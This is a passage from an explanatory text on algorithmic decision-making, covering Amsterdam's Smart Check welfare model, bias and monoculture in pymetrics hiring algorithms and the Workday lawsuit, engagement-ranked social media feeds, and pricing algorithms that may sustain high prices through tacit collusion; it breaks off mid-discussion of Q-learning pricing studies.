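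score = *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₁₅(*x*₁₅)

Staff can therefore see how much each characteristic raised or lowered an applicant's score, which is much harder with a large neural network.

In early tests, the model unfairly singled out migrants and men. The developers then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others, so that the model would no longer link those groups with suspicion. The Digital Speaker reports that the revised model was biased against Dutch nationals and women when the city tried it on real applications. The Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of a joint investigation into the project also mentions a remaining bias against women.

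*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025), the investigation's main article, treats the outcome as a test of whether such programs can ever be fair. The city had concluded from the pilot that Smart Check was neither fair nor effective, and the official register gives September 2023 as its end date.

Reweighting corrects a disparity in one set of cases, but new applicants may differ from that set. Past investigations also make poor training data, for the same reason as past bail decisions: officials learn little about the people they chose not to investigate. Checking a random sample of applications would give a better record, though it would mean investigating some people without any reason to suspect them.

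The city measured the bias, disclosed it in a register and stopped the project, as Kleinberg, Ludwig and their co-authors would have hoped. When journalists filed a public records request, the city also released several versions of the algorithm and data on how it had scored real applicants, MIT Technology Review reports. This openness did not give the city a model worth using, but it let outsiders examine the system in more detail than they could usually examine a caseworker's hunches.

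Welfare applicants can rarely switch to another provider, so their views of these systems deserve some weight. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* summarises research on what benefit recipients think of AI in welfare decisions. People who don't receive benefits consistently overestimated how much recipients trust AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Offering a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly and did not overcome recipients' basic objection.

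## One vendor's hiring algorithms across 156 employers

Unlike someone refused welfare, who has no other office to try, a rejected job seeker can apply to another employer, but that helps less if the next employer screens applicants with the same software. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. By May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used hiring algorithms from a single vendor, HireVue.

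*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies another vendor, pymetrics. It analyses about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics provided the data voluntarily and had no veto over the results.

### Games instead of résumés

Applicants to pymetrics's clients played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and planning. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in pymetrics's database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended those above 0.5, on average 58.2% of applicants. Each position attracted about 2,400 applications, so employers were unlikely to look at the rest.

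The models therefore used resemblance to current employees as a proxy for doing the job well. If those employees are mostly White, a model may learn to favour ways of playing that are more common among White people, even though it receives no names or information about race. In an interview with Smith (2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, gives the example of a game that measures risk tolerance with balloons. People who live near the poverty line may treat risk differently from people who have never missed a meal. Bana presents this as a guess, since the study has no evidence on causes.

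Pymetrics knew about this danger and tried to remove bias from every model. In an earlier study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that their training included a constraint against adverse impact. Pymetrics's own analysis of its results found no gap large enough to attract legal scrutiny.

### The four-fifths rule

American regulators check for adverse impact by comparing selection rates:

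impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

A position shows adverse impact if the ratio is below 0.8, or four fifths, and the gap is too large to put down to chance. Suppose a model recommends 60 of 100 White applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.75. To test for chance, one divides the gap between the rates by its standard error, using the overall rate of 52.5%:

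*z* = 0.15 ÷ √(0.525 × 0.475 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 2.1

The usual threshold is 1.96, so this position shows adverse impact. With only 40 applicants in each group, the same rates would give a *z* of 1.3 and the position would pass.

Over the whole dataset, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The Black rate divided by the White rate is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule and agrees with pymetrics's own analysis. But federal guidelines apply the rule to each job separately, and Bommasani and colleagues got a different result when they applied it that way.

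| Group | Positions with enough data | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them | Recommendations lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% | 11,513 |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% | 29,320 |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% | 647 |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% | 1,519 |

The last column estimates how many more applications would have earned a recommendation if the models in those positions had recommended the group as often as the most selected group. Testing hundreds of positions will produce some large gaps by chance, so the analysis used a stricter threshold than 1.96. Without that correction, 136 positions (17.6%) showed adverse impact on Black applicants. Gaps between men and women were rare, with adverse impact on women in under 2% of positions.

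An invented example with two jobs shows how pooling can hide such a gap.

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 240 of 300 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 1.00 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 (30%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Both together | 270 of 400 (67.5%) | 230 of 400 (57.5%) | 1.17 |

The finance model clearly fails the test, but the pooled figures make Black applicants look favoured because most of them applied for the job that was easier to get. Pooling can also show a gap that exists in no single job, if one group applies more often for the jobs that are hardest to get.

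### What adverse impact leaves open

The study compares each group with the most selected group in the same position. It has no data on the human screening that pymetrics replaced, or on the racial make-up of the employees the models learned from, so it cannot show whether the models reproduced, amplified or reduced an earlier disparity. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, says that the tools "increase racial bias", but the paper has no earlier rate to compare with.

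One possible comparison with human hiring is a study by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large American companies between 2019 and 2021. They found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. This figure measures something different from pymetrics's 10.6%, though the two are close. The economists varied the names on otherwise comparable résumés, whereas pymetrics's applicants were real people who may have differed in many ways that matter for the job.

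Those differences also matter legally. Adverse impact can lead to an investigation, but an employer may be able to justify a test that measures what the job requires. Bommasani and colleagues could not check whether the games predict job performance, or whether a less discriminatory model would have worked equally well for the employer.

About 60% of applicants did not state their race. The researchers think they undercounted the harm as a result, since many positions had too little data to test and many affected applicants are missing from the totals. The rates could be too high or too low if people who state their race differ from those who don't. The dataset is global, and London is the most common city in it, so American law would not cover every position that failed the test.

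### Rejected everywhere

A person suffers "systemic rejection" when pymetrics recommends them for none of the positions they apply for. This happened to 10% of the people who applied for four positions and 4% of those who applied for ten. The 10% figure is much more reliable because it is based on 35,712 applicants, while only 522 people applied for exactly ten positions, about 21 of whom were rejected from all of them. About 84% of applicants applied for only one position, so for them systemic rejection is the same as an ordinary rejection.

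Some people would fail everywhere by bad luck even if the models had nothing in common. To allow for this, Bommasani and colleagues asked how often a group of strangers, each applying for one of the same positions, would all fail. If the positions recommend shares *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on up to *s*ₖ of their applicants, the baseline is

chance of *k* rejections = (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × … × (1 − *s*ₖ)

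At pymetrics's average rejection rate of 41.8%, this baseline gives an applicant about a 3% chance of being rejected from all of four positions and a 0.02% chance for ten. These figures are rough because the researchers used the actual rejection rates for each applicant's positions. They found more systemic rejection than the baseline predicts at every number of applications.

Forty-two models were in use at more than one company, though few people applied to two companies that shared one. More often, companies used different models to assess the same stored data about an applicant. Pymetrics kept the results of an applicant's games for 330 days and reused them for later applications, so a bad session could count against someone for most of a year.

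The researchers then asked whether the rejected applicants could have succeeded by applying more widely. Pymetrics ran 495 models on a random sample of applicants and obtained usable results for 939. Each would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models. Since nobody applies for every job, the researchers also simulated applications to a narrower set: the models that had assessed the applicant, plus any others that had assessed some of the same people as those models. This raised the average number of models available to each applicant from 1.23 to 145.

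When the researchers drew models at random from these sets, it took 25 applications to bring the rate of systemic rejection below 0.1%. With independent decisions, ten would have been enough. Coin tosses give about the same figure, since the chance of ten tails in a row is 1 in 1,024. The 0.1% is an average over applicants, and an applicant whom only 52 of the 495 models would recommend still has about a 6% chance of being rejected by all 25 randomly chosen models.

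### Does a shared vendor explain it?

Bommasani and colleagues attribute the excess rejections to the shared vendor. They point out that the fictitious applicants in the economists' study, who faced many different screening systems, were rejected everywhere about as often as would be expected if the decisions were independent. This baseline fitted the actual rates well over all numbers of applications, although for applicants with ten applications it was 6.4% and the actual rate was 3.2%.

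However, rejections might also cluster for reasons other than a shared vendor. Suppose half of all applicants are strong and fail 20% of the time, the other half are weak and fail 80% of the time, and every employer decides separately, with its own software or none.

| Applications | Rejected everywhere if all applicants are alike | Rejected everywhere if half are strong and half weak |
|---|---|---|
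| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 20.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.4% |

The last column far exceeds the baseline without any monoculture, because employers agree about who is weak. Real applicants surely differ in strength, but the fictitious ones hardly did, because the economists had deliberately made their résumés equally appealing. Their outcomes should therefore be nearly independent whatever software the companies used. The same résumé also rarely went to two positions, so Bommasani and colleagues had to treat résumés as belonging to one person if they shared a name, race, sex and several other details.

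Reusing the same game results must produce some of the clustering, but the study can't show how much. The researchers acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality. A better test would send the same real applicants through pymetrics and several unrelated screening systems, then compare how often the systems agree.

### Would many algorithms be fairer than one?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be left without a job however many algorithms the firms use. Even if every firm uses the same algorithm, a candidate rejected by one may be hired by another, because the runner-up at the first firm may be the best candidate left when the next one hires.

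The paper illustrates this with three candidates and two firms that hire one person each. If the firms share a ranking, candidate C is not hired when ranked last, which happens in 2 of the 6 possible rankings. If each firm has its own ranking, C is not hired in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings, so the chance is one in three either way.

This is a good reply to the claim that monoculture must leave more people unemployed, but it is less convincing against the complaint that the same people keep missing out. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm will respond to changes such as new credentials or better recent work. But Pymetrics's models scored applicants only on the games, which an applicant could not replay for 330 days.

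Monoculture could also exclude a whole social group, but Hedden and Raghavan show that this risk depends on the algorithms. If every algorithm ranks some group at the bottom, sharing a single one is sure to exclude a group, while a mixture might not. If no algorithm does this, a single one won't exclude any group, but a mixture still could by accident. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect and correct when there is only one algorithm to examine.

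They take the loss of information more seriously. In their simulations, firms that each made their own imperfect estimate of 1,000 candidates hired better people on average than firms that shared one estimate. A single algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates did best, but building one could be expensive because somebody would have to collect all that information.

A shared algorithm may also keep choosing familiar kinds of candidate and never learn about the others. Suppose candidate A has an estimated score of 60, give or take 5, and candidate B has 55, give or take 20. An algorithm that always picks the highest estimate picks A. One designed also to learn about uncertain candidates might rank people by the top of their range, 65 for A and 75 for B, and pick B. Hedden and Raghavan cite research by Li and colleagues, who compared these approaches on interview and hiring data from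 a Fortune 500 company. The algorithm designed to learn chose a more diverse set of candidates, because estimates for people from minority backgrounds were more uncertain.

### People, algorithms and résumés

Other research also suggests that screening software can help people whom recruiters overlook. Bommasani and colleagues cite Bo Cowgill's 2020 study of résumé screening and a 2018 study of managers' discretion by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li as evidence that following an algorithm can bring in better applicants, less traditional ones, or both. But they also cite a 2024 study of a large company by Moa Bursell and Lambros Roumbanis, in which people's decisions were more discriminatory with algorithmic recommendations than without. As with bail, the effect may depend largely on which recommendations people follow.

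Human recruiters are not independent of one another either. Hedden and Raghavan point to evidence that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent. A candidate with such an accent could face much the same prejudice at every firm, even if the firms share no software.

The pymetrics results may not apply to software that reads résumés, which often contain clues to race and sex. Amazon nearly used a tool that had learned from its training data to disfavour women. Removing names may not be enough to prevent bias. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in 2024 that AI makes racist decisions about people based on their dialect. Buying from different vendors may not prevent monoculture either. Bommasani and colleagues warn that algorithms from different companies can reject the same people if they share training data or an underlying model.

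### Mobley v. Workday

The main American lawsuit over such software is against Workday. More than 11,500 organisations use its products. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says it blocked him from more than 100 jobs (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

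In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective claim for age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have joined. The judge has also let claims under California law go ahead because Workday is based there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

The plaintiffs now want to represent much larger groups, which Workday says would include millions of applicants. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to refuse and to break up the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says it made none of the hiring decisions. It adds that two companies built the three disputed features, using different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to set them up.

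If that is right, applicants may have faced many different systems under one brand name. The dispute over whether they can sue together is therefore partly about whether Workday's software is a monoculture. The court has yet to decide whether the software discriminated against anyone. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

### Rules on hiring algorithms

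New York City was the first to regulate hiring algorithms directly, with Local Law 144 of 2021. The law relies on independent bias audits and carries penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation. Bommasani and colleagues think it has two weaknesses. Employers have some discretion over whether the law applies to them, and many have published nothing. The city's guidance also seems to tell auditors to combine data from different positions and even different employers, a practice that made pymetrics's results look acceptable.

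Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using their reliance on AI as a defence against discrimination claims, Mills reports. The EU's AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk, but The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the duties for such systems from August 2026 to December 2027 at the earliest.

Federal policy in the United States is moving the other way. The four-fifths rule is part of disparate impact law, under which an employer can be liable for a practice that harms one group more than another, even without intending it. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional. The office argued that the law covers only practices that "reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination", as quoted in *DOJ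 concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026). The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on unintentional discrimination in hiring for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The opinion does not bind the courts, but if they adopted its view, an employer could lawfully use a model like those at pymetrics as long as the disparity was plausibly an accident. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. That test would apply to pymetrics's games whatever their makers intended.

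## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

Social media feeds used to show posts from followed accounts, with the newest first. Most large platforms now give the top places to the posts a user is most likely to react to. They measure these reactions, known as engagement, in clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. The company scores posts whenever somebody opens its app, and that person's reactions help decide what they see next.

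Critics argue that people react most to anger and to attacks on the other side, so a feed that maximises reactions will show more of both than its users would choose. Defenders reply that people's clicks are good evidence of what they want. To test these claims, researchers usually compare a ranked feed with a chronological one.

### How a feed scores a post

For each post it might show, the platform's software predicts how likely the user is to react in various ways. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

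score = *w*₁ × P(like) + *w*₂ × P(reply) + *w*₃ × P(share) + …

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains engagement ranking in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* In 2023 Twitter became the first major platform to publish the weights it gives to predicted reactions when ranking posts. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that the platform, renamed X in July 2023, released new code in January 2026. X still ranks posts by a weighted combination of predicted reactions.

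X's 2023 weights counted a predicted reply up to 27 times as much as a predicted like, according to *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026). JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned analysis of the newer code, gives a weight of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, a ratio of ten. The table applies these ratios to two posts with invented probabilities.

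| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts the same as a like | Score at 10 times | Score at 27 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.105 | 0.150 | 0.235 |
| A provocative political claim | 4% | 5% | 0.045 | 0.270 | 0.695 |

The political claim ranks above the photo once a reply counts for more than four times as much as a like. The formula gives an angry reply the same weight as a friendly one. When someone replies only to argue, the software therefore predicts more replies to such posts and will tend to show that person more of them.

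The heavy weight on replies has an innocent explanation, since replies are much rarer than likes and would otherwise hardly affect the ranking. The formula also subtracts points for the chance that the user will report the post or block its author, so posts likely to provoke those reactions can sink. But a post that people dislike may still rise if they reply to it instead.

Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, in *Ranking for engagement*, model what happens when reactions feed back into the ranking. A post gains one point of popularity when somebody clicks on it, and *η* extra points if that person also likes or shares it. In the long run its popularity is roughly proportional to

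1 + *ημ*

where *μ* is the chance that a reader likes or shares it. Suppose that this chance is 5% for a moderate post and 20% for an extreme one. If *η* is 0, the two are equally popular. If *η* is 20, they score 2 and 5, and the extreme post ranks higher. The result depends on the assumption that people with extreme views react more often than moderates. Germano and colleagues also analysed surveys from Italy and the United States, which suggest that Facebook contributed to political extremism when it gave some reactions more weight in 2018. Surveys are weaker evidence than an experiment, because other things changed in those years too.

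### What people see

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared ranked and chronological feeds for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and the ten newest from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in a random order.

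The table gives the differences in standard deviations. For scale, if two bell curves are 0.47 standard deviations apart, a random draw from the higher one exceeds a random draw from the lower one about 63% of the time.

| Ranked feed compared with chronological feed | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger that the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger that the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
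| Whether the reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Political tweets in the ranked feed were also more partisan (0.24) and more hostile to the other side (0.24). The ranking made readers feel angrier, but also slightly happier (0.12).

The researchers could not control Twitter's algorithm, which may have changed during their study. In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, William Brady and colleagues avoided this problem by building their own feeds on Bluesky, which lets outsiders do so. For eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, they randomly assigned 2,000 American users to a feed ranked by engagement, a chronological feed or a redesigned one.

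Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that moral outrage and political content rose the most under engagement ranking, by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it compared with the chronological feed. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) puts the rise in political posts after the election at 57.3%, so the figure of nearly 80% presumably refers to outrage.

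Ranking also changes whose posts users see. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, compared the first 100 posts in the ranked and unranked feeds of several hundred X users in 2023. Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the ranked feed, and posts from political activists appeared 27% more often. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the ranked feed, and liberal posts were 3% more likely.

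Engagement may not explain every political skew. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 tests with automated accounts. Most accounts first watched up to 400 videos favouring one party, and the researchers then recorded what TikTok recommended. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content favouring their own party than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts were also more than twice as likely to see attacks on their own party (14.2% against 5.8%).

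Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 models of what TikTok would recommend if it followed only public measures such as likes, comments and plays. The actual skew in TikTok's recommendations was much larger than these models predicted. The researchers leave the cause open. It could still be engagement that outsiders cannot see, since TikTok also has private data such as how long each person watches a video.

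### What people react to and what they say they want

Economists call the preferences people show through their behaviour "revealed" and those they report when asked "stated". Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so their revealed preferences favoured it. Yet participants in the Twitter audit only slightly preferred the ranked feed's tweets overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm did a poor job of satisfying stated preferences about politics.

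In their study of X, Epstein and colleagues found a similar gap in people's broader values. In autumn 2024, 715 American users reported their own values and let the researchers collect their feeds. A language model labelled the values expressed in each post, using a list of 19 from a widely used psychological theory. The researchers used rank correlations, which are 1 when two lists are in the same order and −1 when one list is in the reverse order of the other.

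People's own values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted from among those posts. People had chosen accounts that suited them fairly well, and the algorithm tended to pick the posts that suited them less. Participants thought the feed matched their values better than it did.

The values in posts that people liked or reposted correlated with their own at between 0.22 and 0.41, but for posts they replied to, the correlation was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. If Democrats often reply to posts that offend their values, and X weights replies heavily, it may keep showing them more of those posts. This could explain why the mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

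Epstein and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested this loop causally. Their evidence on replies is thin, since only 6.8% of the 961 reactions they recorded from 149 people were replies, or about 65. The weight of 27 also comes from code published more than a year before they collected the feeds.

These studies make it hard to treat engagement as a simple record of what users want. It is a proxy, like medical spending in the health case, and the error seems to be largest for politics. Stated preferences can also be wrong, since people may give survey answers that flatter them or enjoy an argument they would never have asked for.

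### Dominance in the feed

A feed could favour dominance by promoting messages that support a hierarchy, or by giving some parties far more attention than others. Epstein and colleagues tested something close to the first. They grouped the values into four clusters and estimated how each cluster affected a post's chance of promotion. On the paper's scale, a positive number means promotion.

| Cluster | Examples | Effect |
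|---|---|---|
| Conservation (of the social order) | Conformity, security, tradition | +0.133 |
| Openness to change | Independence, novelty | +0.034 |
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | −0.036 |
| Self-transcendence | Caring, concern for everyone, protecting nature | −0.054 |

The first and last rows fit the claim that engagement ranking supports hierarchy, since hierarchies depend on people following rules and may weaken when people care about everyone equally. The third row counts against this claim, because posts about power and achievement most openly express a desire to be on top. The study measured the values expressed in posts, not who gained power as a result. A post calling for security could come from a frightened minority as easily as from a ruling group.

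The evidence that ranking concentrates attention is clearer. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the feeds of 188 left-leaning users and 188 similar right-leaning users from the Twitter audit. On a measure of concentration that is zero when every account reaches the same number of users, the chronological feeds scored 0.24 and the ranked feeds 0.46.

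Much of the increase came from the account of Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter four months earlier. It appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of the 376 users and in the ranked feeds of 179. The Associated Press appeared in 52 users' chronological feeds but only 12 users' ranked feeds. Accounts gained reach if they posted more material that stirred up conflict or if Musk had replied to or retweeted them. After the researchers controlled for these and other characteristics, right-leaning accounts had no advantage over neutral ones, but left-leaning accounts still did worse.

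An owner who sets the rules for everyone and also gets the most attention comes close to dominance as defined earlier. It is less clear whether anyone intended this. Participants also followed Musk's account more than any other, and a popular account might gain from engagement ranking without special treatment. The code that Twitter released contained a label for Musk's tweets, but Efstratiou and colleagues think it was probably for testing. Their analysis is correlational, so it cannot show whether the outcome was intended.

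Paying for prominence seems to have mattered less. The released code multiplied paying subscribers' scores by two to four, but subscribers in this sample gained no more reach than unverified accounts. The Knight First Amendment Institute article had warned against assuming that such a multiplier increases audience by the same factor.

### What people come to believe and do

A feed can change what people see without changing how they view others, what they think about politics or how they act, but perceptions of other people seem to shift fairly easily. In the Twitter audit, participants felt worse about the other political side (−0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own (0.08) after reading tweets from the ranked feed, though the researchers asked them immediately after each tweet. In the Bluesky experiment, people with the engagement feed overestimated how much the users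 around them disliked the other party.

The Bluesky users also misjudged how acceptable others found toxic posts. Kellogg Insight reports that they underestimated others' tolerance, and Brady suggests this was because they had seen many people object. Northwestern University quotes Brady as describing the opposite error. Both sources call the direction unexpected, which fits Kellogg's version better. In earlier experiments with 7,295 people on a simulated platform, described in *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*, engagement ranking also distorted people's sense of what is normal.

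The best-known evidence on political attitudes comes from experiments that academics ran on Facebook and Instagram with their owner, Meta, during the 2020 US election. The researchers replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for some users, removed reshared posts for others, and showed others fewer posts from like-minded sources. These changes altered what people saw but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

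Gauthier and colleagues suspected that turning an algorithm off might not undo its earlier effects. In summer 2023 they paid 4,965 American X users to use either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. About a quarter were already using the chronological feed, so the experiment turned the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

Turning the ranked feed off had no significant effect on political attitudes, as in the Meta experiments. Turning it on moved attitudes to policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25.2% of those who switched to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed with the chronological one. Neither change affected which party people supported or their affective polarisation, which is the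 gap between how warmly they feel towards their own party and the other one.

The accounts that people followed may explain why the effects differed. Among those who switched to the ranked feed, 11.7% followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. They would keep seeing these accounts even in a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues calculated that the chronological feeds of those who switched now held 60% more posts from conservative accounts. Studies that use the chronological feed as a baseline will therefore miss part of the algorithm's effect if it has already influenced whom people follow.

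People who choose a chronological feed are unusual and may respond differently for reasons the researchers did not measure, which could explain the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off. Only 1,206 participants were in the chronological group. The results also come from one platform under one owner, and the shift appeared mainly among Republicans and independents.

On X, turning the algorithm on increased people's use of the platform by 0.14 standard deviations and changed whom they followed. On Bluesky, the engagement feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. Kellogg Insight reports that hardly anyone in the study reacted to the contentious posts. A small group of very active users can therefore supply most of the reactions that push such posts into everyone else's feed.

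These experiments changed the feeds of a small share of users, while everyone else kept posting for the usual audience. They therefore could not measure what happens when politicians, journalists or language models trained to write engaging posts adapt to what the ranking rewards. That effect could be larger than any described above, but a platform would have to change the feeds of whole communities to measure it.

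### Feeds with other objectives

Milli and colleagues simulated a feed based on stated preferences by re-ranking each person's roughly 20 tweets according to whether that person wanted to see more like them. The resulting feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. The results may differ on a real platform, which has far more posts to choose from.

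The redesigned feed on Bluesky reduced the influence of extreme users who post a lot. People who used it saw less outrage and toxic content than those who used the engagement feed, judged more accurately how acceptable others found toxic posts, and enjoyed Bluesky more after the election. According to Northwestern University, the feed also made toxic posts less likely to appear, but Kellogg Insight says that it did not moderate content. If it did rank toxic posts lower, the fall in toxicity is less surprising, but the greater enjoyment is still interesting. Bluesky's users lean left, so people elsewhere might react differently.

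The largest test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), used a browser extension to re-rank Facebook, Reddit and X feeds on the computers of 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 election. It compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives, which favoured, for example, compassionate and well-reasoned posts or news from credible sources.

Taken together, the alternative rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year. The change is small, and the gap was only one of ten main outcomes. If the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level. The finding is more credible because the estimates for all five rankings were in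 the same direction and an earlier ten-day experiment on X had produced a fall of 2.1 points.

People reported slightly worse experiences with the alternative rankings, in contrast to the Bluesky result. The decline came mainly from the ranking that added news and another that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. A ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarisation without significantly worsening users' experience.

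The effect on the platforms' business was mixed. Each day, people spent about 22 seconds less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Apparently, X could have had slightly less polarised users who also spent more time on the platform. Stray and colleagues infer that platforms do not always have to choose between what is good for society and what is good for business.

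Facebook would have had to give up some engagement, and a company that fears losing users to a rival may refuse to give up even a little. Germano and colleagues propose a tax on likes and shares, which would make it less profitable for any platform to weight them heavily.

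## Pricing algorithms that keep prices high without an agreement

When sellers compete on price, the fear of losing customers to a rival usually keeps prices down. Economists worry that pricing software could weaken this pressure. If every seller's program learns that price cuts are unprofitable, prices could stay high even though the sellers never spoke to each other and nobody programmed the software to keep prices high.

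### Why a patient seller might not undercut

Most of the laboratory research uses versions of one simulated market. Two sellers offer similar products that cost them $1 each to supply, and both set a price in every round. The cheaper seller attracts more buyers but not all of them, and some people buy nothing if both prices are high. With 100 potential buyers, the market's demand formula gives these profits per round:

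| Seller's own price | Profit if the rival charges $1.47 | Profit if the rival charges $1.92 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $22 | $37 |
| $1.92 | $12 | $34 |

The competitive price is $1.47. When both sellers charge it, neither can earn more in that round by changing its own price. The monopoly price, which a single company would charge if it owned both products, is $1.92. Both sellers earn more at $1.92 than at $1.47, but either could gain another $3 by cutting its price to $1.47 while the other stayed at $1.92, or $7 by cutting it to $1.66. If the market lasted only one round, neither could count on the other to charge $1.92.

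In a market that continues, a price cut can provoke retaliation. Suppose the rival responds to a cut by charging $1.47 for ever. The seller that cut its price to $1.47 gains $3 once and then loses $12 in every later round. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, work out how patient a seller must be to resist the temptation. If *δ* is the value today of $1 of profit in the next round, the seller keeps its price high when

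*δ* ≥ (profit from undercutting − profit at the high price) ÷ (profit from undercutting − profit at the competitive price)

Here the threshold is (37 − 34) ÷ (37 − 22), or 0.2. Both sellers need at least this much patience, and each must be able to notice the other's price cuts. If a rival notices a cut with probability *ρ*, the threshold becomes 3 ÷ (3 + 12*ρ*). It is 0.2 if the rival always notices and 0.71 if it notices one time in ten. If the rival never notices, no seller is patient enough.

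Economists call this tacit collusion, because the threat of retaliation keeps prices high without an agreement. The theory shows only that high prices can last. Two equally patient sellers who always charge $1.47 would also have no reason to change, so researchers have to test which outcome a given program reaches.

### Trial and error, and German petrol stations

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues published the best-known evidence that software can learn to collude by trial and error. They used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how profitable each price is in each situation. The program first tries many prices at random, and later mostly picks the one with the best estimate. Two such programs reached prices above the competitive level. Lee (2026) explains in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that they also learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high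 price. Other researchers have argued that some such results arise because the programs stop exploring too early, not because they learned to coordinate.

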